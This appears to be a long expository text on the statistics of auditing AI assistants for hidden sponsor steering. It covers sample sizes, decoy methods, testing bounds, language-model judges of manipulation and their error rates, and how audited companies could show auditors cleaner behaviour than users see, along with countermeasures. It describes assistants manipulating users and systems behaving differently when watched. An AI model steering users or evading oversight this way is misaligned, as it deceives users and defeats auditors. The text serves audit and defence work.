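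Each topic now has to pass a threshold of 0.005%, so the 1.96 in the formula becomes 4.06. Detecting a tilt of 10 points then takes about 600 independent documents per topic instead of 194. That number grows slowly as topics are added, and would be about 985 with a million topics. The total is the larger burden, because 1,000 topics take 600,000 documents, or 120,000 answers with five documents each. At Żatuchin's estimate of half a cent per API call, the answers would cost about $600. Labelling the documents would probably be harder than paying for the answers.

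The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among reported topics, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It ranks the topics from the strongest evidence to the weakest and relaxes the threshold as it moves down the list. If 100 of the 1,000 topics have a tilt of 10 points, about 340 documents per topic are enough for 80% power with a 5% limit. If only one topic is tilted, the procedure barely reduces the number of documents needed.

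An auditor can also combine all the topics into one test of whether the assistant favours a sponsor on average. This takes only 194 documents if each comes from a different topic, but this test may miss steering that affects only a few topics.

Each added variable forces a similar choice between a larger sample and less precise results. An auditor who wants a separate answer for eight kinds of hospital needs 194 documents for each, or 1,552 in total. Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) describe this trade-off in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*. They had volunteers post 477 advertisements to test how Google and Facebook enforced their political advertising rules in 2018. Facebook wrongly blocked 4.2% of the ads overall but 17.5% of those for government websites, a difference that a simpler audit could have missed.

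### Decoys

An auditor can estimate from the data how large a difference chance would produce, instead of calculating a threshold. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) developed a method that uses decoys to find which kinds of question a model gets wrong. The same steps would work for finding which kinds get tilted answers.

The auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as "mentions a medical device", and splits the questions into two sets. In the first set, the auditor compares the answers to questions that have each property with the answers to those that don't. The auditor also makes decoys, each by shuffling one property's yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy has no real connection to the answers, so any difference it shows is due to chance.

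The auditor then chooses a threshold at which few decoys pass. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings is:

(L / K) × decoys that pass / real properties that pass

Suppose there are 40 properties and 100 decoys. If ten properties and two decoys show a difference of at least 15 points, the estimate is 0.4 × 2 / 10, or 8%, below the 10% limit that Repantis and colleagues used. The auditor then tests the ten properties on the second set of questions and reports only those that show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction.

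The second check matters because the largest of many differences is usually partly due to chance. In one test, a property that differed by 36 points in the first set differed by only 5 points in the second.

The decoy method is no better than standard statistics at preventing false reports. When Repantis and colleagues removed all real patterns from one set of test questions, the decoy method reported at least one pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure followed by the same second check. In a separate run, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the decoy method's rate from 8.4% to 3.7%.

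Decoys also can't make up for a small sample. With 115 to 160 questions, the method confirmed a real difference of 10 points only 1.5% to 3.7% of the time. Reaching 80% power required a difference of about 36 to 47 points, depending on the set of questions.

### Limits that no design removes

All the sample sizes so far assume that the auditor knows which side each document takes. Without this information, the auditor can only test whether the assistant draws on a different mix of websites than it should, which is much harder to detect.

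Paninski's *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* covers the case in which a fair system would pick each of m websites equally often. An assistant that prefers some websites will return to them more often than a fair one would, so the auditor can count repeats. Paninski proved that the auditor needs at least on the order of √m / ε² documents, where ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and fair probabilities. With fewer documents, every possible test misses at least one skew of that size.

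If the auditor instead compares two assistants whose preferences are both unknown, the audit needs more queries. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013) proved in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* that the number needed is on the order of the larger of m^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and √m / ε². A tilt of 10 points moves 10% of the probability from one group of websites to another, so ε is 0.2.

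| Websites | Compared with a known fair mix | Compared with another assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 85,000 |

The proofs leave out a constant factor, so the table shows how fast the requirement grows, not the exact number of documents. The table also describes the worst case, in which the skew is spread thinly over many websites. A concentrated skew, such as an assistant sending a tenth of its users to one manufacturer's page, is easy to detect.

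Chan and colleagues require a correct answer only two-thirds of the time, but greater certainty takes only moderately more queries. Under the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), cutting the chance of error from one-third to 5% raises the first of the two terms by about 40% and the second by about 65%.

The auditor faces a more basic problem when testing whether an assistant favours device A among equally relevant documents. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that this is impossible to test without further assumptions if relevance is a continuous score. If a test keeps its false positive rate at 5% for every honest assistant, however relevance affects the assistant's choices, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given form of steering, which is no better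 than accusing 5% of assistants at random.

More queries can't rule out an honest explanation for the assistant's choices if an honest rule can be arbitrarily sensitive to relevance, because no two documents have exactly the same relevance. If the assistant picks a favourable study with a relevance score of 0.8132 over an unfavourable one with 0.8131, an extremely sensitive honest rule could explain the choice. An even more sensitive rule could explain a larger sample of such choices.

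Auditors can test for favouritism if they assume more. If relevance has only a few grades, they can compare documents within each grade, although the documents in a grade may still differ slightly. They can also assume that the assistant's choices change smoothly with relevance. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists this among several assumptions.

In Shah and Peters's test, the auditor uses relevance to predict how likely the assistant is to pick each document and how likely the document is to favour device A. Suppose the predictions for one document are 30% and 50%, and the assistant picks it and the document does favour device A. The errors are 0.7 and 0.5, and their product is 0.35. If the assistant responds only to relevance, these products average about zero over many documents. A clearly positive average indicates favouritism if both predictions are accurate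 enough. If they are poor, the test can indicate favouritism where there is none.

The impossibility result doesn't apply when the auditor knows the probability of sponsorship at every level of relevance. An auditor who picks the sponsor by coin flip in a controlled test knows that this probability is always one half.

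## Rare, targeted and concealed steering

An assistant might steer users on a handful of topics and behave normally on the rest. An audit that averages over all topics dilutes this effect. If 1% of topics carry a tilt of 10 percentage points, the average tilt is 0.1 points. The sample needed to detect a tilt grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting the 0.1-point average takes 10,000 times as many documents as detecting a 10-point tilt.

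The table compares four ways of looking for the same steering. Each of the 1,000 topics has an evenly split pool, and the assistant tilts ten of the topics by 10 points in the sponsor's favour.

| Audit | Documents needed |
|---|---|
| Test one tilted topic that the auditor already suspects | 194 |
| Pool a shortlist of 50 topics, five of them tilted | 19,600 |
| Test all 1,000 topics separately | 600,000 |
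| Pool all 1,000 topics | About 2 million |

Knowing which topics to test saves far more work than any refinement of the statistics. The shortlist in the second row misses half of the tilted topics, but it requires a hundredth of the sample needed when pooling all topics. An auditor could draw up such a list from a company's advertising contracts or users' complaints.

Testing the topics separately would find about eight of the ten tilted ones. An auditor who only has to prove one case needs fewer documents, about 230 per topic or 230,000 in total, for an 80% chance of catching at least one of the ten. Pooling requires fewer documents than testing for all ten separately once the assistant tilts more than about 18 topics in 1,000, provided every tilt favours the same side.

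The pooled test also needs very accurate labels, because collecting more documents won't correct a bias in the labelling. If a labelling model is 0.2 percentage points more accurate on favourable documents than on unfavourable ones, an honest assistant will appear to have a tilt of 0.1 points, which is as large as the effect the auditor is looking for.

Targeting particular users dilutes the average effect further. If the assistant tilts the same ten topics for only one user in ten, the average tilt falls to 0.01 points and the pooled audit needs about 200 million documents.

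### What a clean sample rules out

Auditors often report that they checked some number of cases and found nothing. By the rule of three, after n clean random samples, the rate of steering could still be up to about 3/n. If steering occurs in a share r of conversations, the chance that n random conversations contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n.

If an auditor finds no steering in 300 conversations, up to 1% of the assistant's conversations could still be steered. With 3,000 clean conversations, the limit falls to 0.1%, which is still 1,000 steered answers a day for an assistant that answers a million questions a day. These limits apply only to the kind of conversation the auditor sampled, so clean answers about cameras aren't evidence that answers about surgical equipment are clean.

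The rule is optimistic here because it assumes that the auditor can recognise a steered answer on sight, but a single steered answer looks ordinary. In the hospital example, the most suspicious answer possible is a list of five favourable studies, and an honest assistant produces such a list 1.6% of the time. Over 300 answers, it has more than a 99% chance of producing at least one. The auditor therefore can't treat each such list as proof, and has to check whether there are more of them than an honest assistant would be expected to produce.

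Suppose the assistant steers 1% of its answers and includes only favourable studies in them. One-sided lists then rise from 1.6% to 2.6% of answers, and the auditor needs about 1,500 answers to detect the rise, five times as many as the rule of three gives. If the steered answers instead contain favourable studies 70% of the time, one-sided lists rise to only 1.8%, and the auditor needs about 56,000 answers.

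### Judges that read individual answers

Instead of counting documents, an auditor can have a person or a language model read each conversation and flag the ones that look manipulative. This works well when manipulation is common, but when it is rare, false alarms far outnumber correct flags.

Take a judge that catches 90% of steered conversations and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Steering has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. Of 100,000 conversations, 100 are steered and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 honest ones, which is 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 flags are correct, or 1.8%. This share is the judge's precision, and Bayes' rule gives it directly:

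Precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. Adding a second judge with the same error rates to review only what the first one flagged would raise precision to 24%, but only if the two judges' errors were independent. The errors would not be independent if, for example, both judges were language models that mistook enthusiastic prose for advertising.

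The auditor could also ignore the individual flags and compare how often the judge flags the assistant with and without a sponsor, so that the false alarms cancel out. But the two rates differ by only 0.085 percentage points, and detecting that difference takes about a million conversations from each version.

A better judge helps only if the conversation contains the evidence. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 comes from an assistant that picks favourable studies 70% of the time. If a judge labels every study correctly and flags only lists of five favourable ones, about 1% of its flags will be correct.

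### How language models perform as judges

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, measured these error rates for language models. They instructed two small models to manipulate users in ten ways, including commercial promotion, false authority and emotional pressure, but only on chosen topics. For commercial promotion, the models pushed Mercedes when asked about cars and Lenovo when asked about laptops. The models produced about 4,000 answers, half of them manipulative. Judges then read each answer with either a description of the kind of manipulation to look for or only a general instruction to spot manipulation.

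The table gives average results with the general instruction, which represents an auditor who doesn't know what to expect. The last three columns apply Bayes' rule to those averages.

| Judge | Manipulation missed | False alarms | Correct flags at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 14% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 32% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
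| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 45% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 64% | 14% | 1.6% |

No judge was good at both catching manipulation and avoiding false alarms. Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of the manipulation but also flagged two-thirds of the innocent answers, while o3 rarely raised a false alarm but missed half of the manipulation. These models are all out of date, but the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 doesn't suggest steady progress. The newer model raised half as many false alarms but missed more manipulation.

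A description of the target helped, and GPT-4.1 then missed 12% and raised false alarms on 10%. Commercial promotion was still one of the harder kinds to detect. Even with a description, GPT-4.1 missed 32% of those answers and wrongly flagged 13% of the innocent ones, and o3 missed 64%. If 1% of answers contained commercial promotion, about 5% of GPT-4.1's flags for it would be correct.

Giving the judge all ten descriptions worked poorly compared with giving it only the right one. With all ten, GPT-5.4 missed fewer answers than with the general instruction (18%) but raised twice as many false alarms (21%).

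Some of the false alarms may have been correct detections, because an answer could contain a different kind of manipulation from the one on its label. The test was easy in most other respects, since the manipulation was blatant and appeared in a single answer. A judge has much less to notice when an assistant only selects documents.

### Showing the judge how the assistant searched

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge does better when it also sees an account of how the assistant reached its answer, using five language models and 19 restaurant requests. Each request set several conditions, such as good food on a small budget. The judge saw the candidate restaurants, extracts from customer reviews and a recommendation that either was right or broke exactly one condition. The researchers varied the account of the assistant's work from none to eight steps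 that supposedly checked every condition.

The judges rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the account said, and nearly always named the condition that the restaurant broke. A confident account therefore did not make them less careful, which had been the worry. But false alarms, where they rejected a good recommendation, rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one.

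Individual models varied widely around the averages. Qwen3-next-80b's rejection rate for the good recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, and the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. The rates for two Claude models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, changes that could be due to chance.

Part of the problem was that the review extracts didn't name the restaurant, which the judges gave as the reason for about 60% of the false alarms. Adding the name eliminated that complaint and, with the longest account, cut Qwen's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, three of the five models raised more false alarms as the account became more detailed, because they often rejected a restaurant if no review positively confirmed a condition.

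The lesson for auditors is to measure a judge's false alarm rate on material that looks exactly like the material in the audit. A rate measured on bare answers won't hold once search logs are attached. How much the extra false alarms matter also depends on how common bad recommendations are. When half of the recommendations are bad, Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account is worth showing only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If the error rates stayed the same and 1 recommendation in 1,000 were bad, a missed error would have to be about 15,000 times as bad.

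The experiment did not test the harder case, steering by selection, in which the assistant leaves out evidence against its recommendation. The review that exposed the bad recommendation was always on the screen. The accounts were also written from templates, not taken from real search logs.

### Warning the user during the conversation

A judge can also warn users directly and let them decide for themselves. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built a cartoon dog that sits beside a chatbot and barks when a language model detects manipulation. In their experiment, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that manipulated them in ten of its 28 replies. For example, it warmly praised one hotel and gave a single flat sentence to another that was cheaper and had higher ratings.

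People could flag any reply they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten. Without warnings, they followed the chatbot's slanted suggestions 71.7% of the time. With dismissible warnings, this fell to 53.7%, and the share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%. Neither a briefing beforehand nor a warning that required a written reply made a significant difference, though with 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

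The warnings changed what people did without making them any more likely to flag a reply or to report manipulation afterwards. They may have interrupted people at the right moment and made them look again at the options, or they may have made people wary of everything. The main measure counted only manipulated decisions, so it can't show whether the warnings also put people off good suggestions.

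That matters because many of the warnings were false. For each person in the group that could dismiss warnings, the detector flagged about four of the 18 replies meant to be honest and missed about one of the ten manipulative ones. The chatbot caused a few of these errors by not following its script. Roughly two warnings in three were correct, but only because more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If 1 reply in 1,000 were manipulative, the same detector would still flag more than a fifth of all replies, but only about one warning in 260 would be correct, and people would probably soon stop paying attention.

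### When auditors and users may get different answers

The audits described so far assume that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. But a company under investigation has a reason to make its system behave better for the auditor than for users. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an audit cannot rule this out if it relies on a single channel that the company controls and knows to be the auditor's. Good answers through that channel are consistent with any treatment of the public, so sending more queries through it doesn't help.

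The concern has some basis in a 2025 Reuters investigation, which reported that Japanese regulators had got a misleadingly clean picture of scam advertising from Meta's public ad library (cited in Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*). A mismatch between channels doesn't prove bad faith on its own, because the differences can be innocent, as they may be between ChatGPT's website and its API.

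#### Comparing with what users see

The most direct remedy is to check the auditor's answers against answers that ordinary users received, for instance from donated conversations. The two sources don't have to match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would differ if the company were honest. Let p be the chance that the comparison comes out as a match for an honest company, and γ the share of answers that the company changes for the auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the expected share of mismatches as:

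Mismatches = γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

Suppose an honest company would produce mismatches 10% of the time, and the auditor makes 100 comparisons. Sixteen or more mismatches would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so 16 is a reasonable threshold. If the company changes one answer in ten, the expected share of mismatches is 18%, and the auditor will find at least 16 about 74% of the time.

In a simulated audit of a model that predicts people's incomes, this kind of check detected the deception 70% of the time with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries. The auditor has to measure p independently, because a company that supplies the figure can choose one that explains the mismatches away, which leaves the test with no power.

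The auditor has to compare averages rather than individual answers, because asking ChatGPT's website the same question twice returned sets of sources that overlapped by only 26% on average. If 60% of the studies in donated answers about device A are favourable, against 50% in the auditor's own answers to similar questions, the usual comparison of two versions applies, and 385 documents from each set of answers are enough to detect the difference. The comparison has to be limited to the affected topic, because pooling donated conversations about everything would dilute the difference.

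#### Knowing the plausible answers in advance

An auditor without users' data can still check whether a system's answers make sense. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) give the auditor a set of questions with known correct answers. A system adjusted to look fair will get some of them wrong, so an unusually high error rate suggests that the auditor isn't seeing the real system.

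In the hospital buyer's case, independent experts could rank the studies of device A by quality before the audit. If the assistant then shows the auditor a selection that looks balanced but omits the strongest studies, the auditor has reason to be suspicious.

The auditor must keep private which answers it considers plausible. A company that knows this can give answers that are both plausible and fair, and the check will find nothing. The check also fails when the auditor expects balanced answers, because a false balance then looks normal. This happens, for example, when the auditor's experts judge the evidence on device A to be evenly split.

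A company could hide more unfairness when the task was harder. In experiments with celebrity photographs and US census data, a dishonest system could often conceal a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. When the task was to detect whether someone in a photograph was smiling, the concealable gap shrank towards zero as the audit grew to 5,000 queries. Honest systems make few errors on that task, so extra errors stand out. On the other tasks, some unfairness stayed hidden even in the largest audits. Deciding which study should come first is probably more like the hard tasks, since honest experts disagree about it.

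#### Hidden check queries

The auditor can also mix in check queries, whose usual answers are already known from the public product. If the answer to one of them differs in the audit, the company has treated the auditor differently. Suppose the audit has n queries, the company changes m of the answers, and k of the queries are checks. Let q be the chance that a check is indistinguishable from the other queries. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one change as:

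P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

In an audit of 400 queries that each return one study, hiding a tilt of 10 points means changing about 40 answers. If q is 0.8, each check has an 8% chance of exposing a change, so 20 checks will expose at least one 81% of the time, and 36 checks 95% of the time. With perfectly disguised checks and 95% confidence, the formula reduces to the rule of three, k ≈ 3n/m.

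Small differences are much easier to hide. Godinot and colleagues note that in an audit of 400 queries split equally between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. The same 36 checks would then catch the company only 13% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time would take about 750 checks, more than the audit's 400 queries.

They therefore propose hiding the audit. The company answers a much larger set of questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads a random part of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone look up entries in a database without revealing which ones. A dishonest company would have to change answers throughout the larger set, which leaves more changed answers for the checks to find. For one data set on criminal defendants, the calculated chance of detection with 50 checks rose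 from 68% to 90%. For a data set on hate speech, in which the smaller group made up 8% of cases, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

Such a scheme needs a regulator who can require the company to take part. It was also designed for systems that give the same answer every time. An assistant's answers vary, so a changed answer to one check query proves little. The auditor would need to use questions that the assistant almost always answers the same way, or ask each question many times and compare the averages.

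Choosing the questions more cleverly may not help. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) considered a company that may replace its model after the audit as long as the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. If the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing questions beats picking them at random. An auditor who wants to know how the assistant behaves next year therefore has to keep asking new random questions after the first audit.
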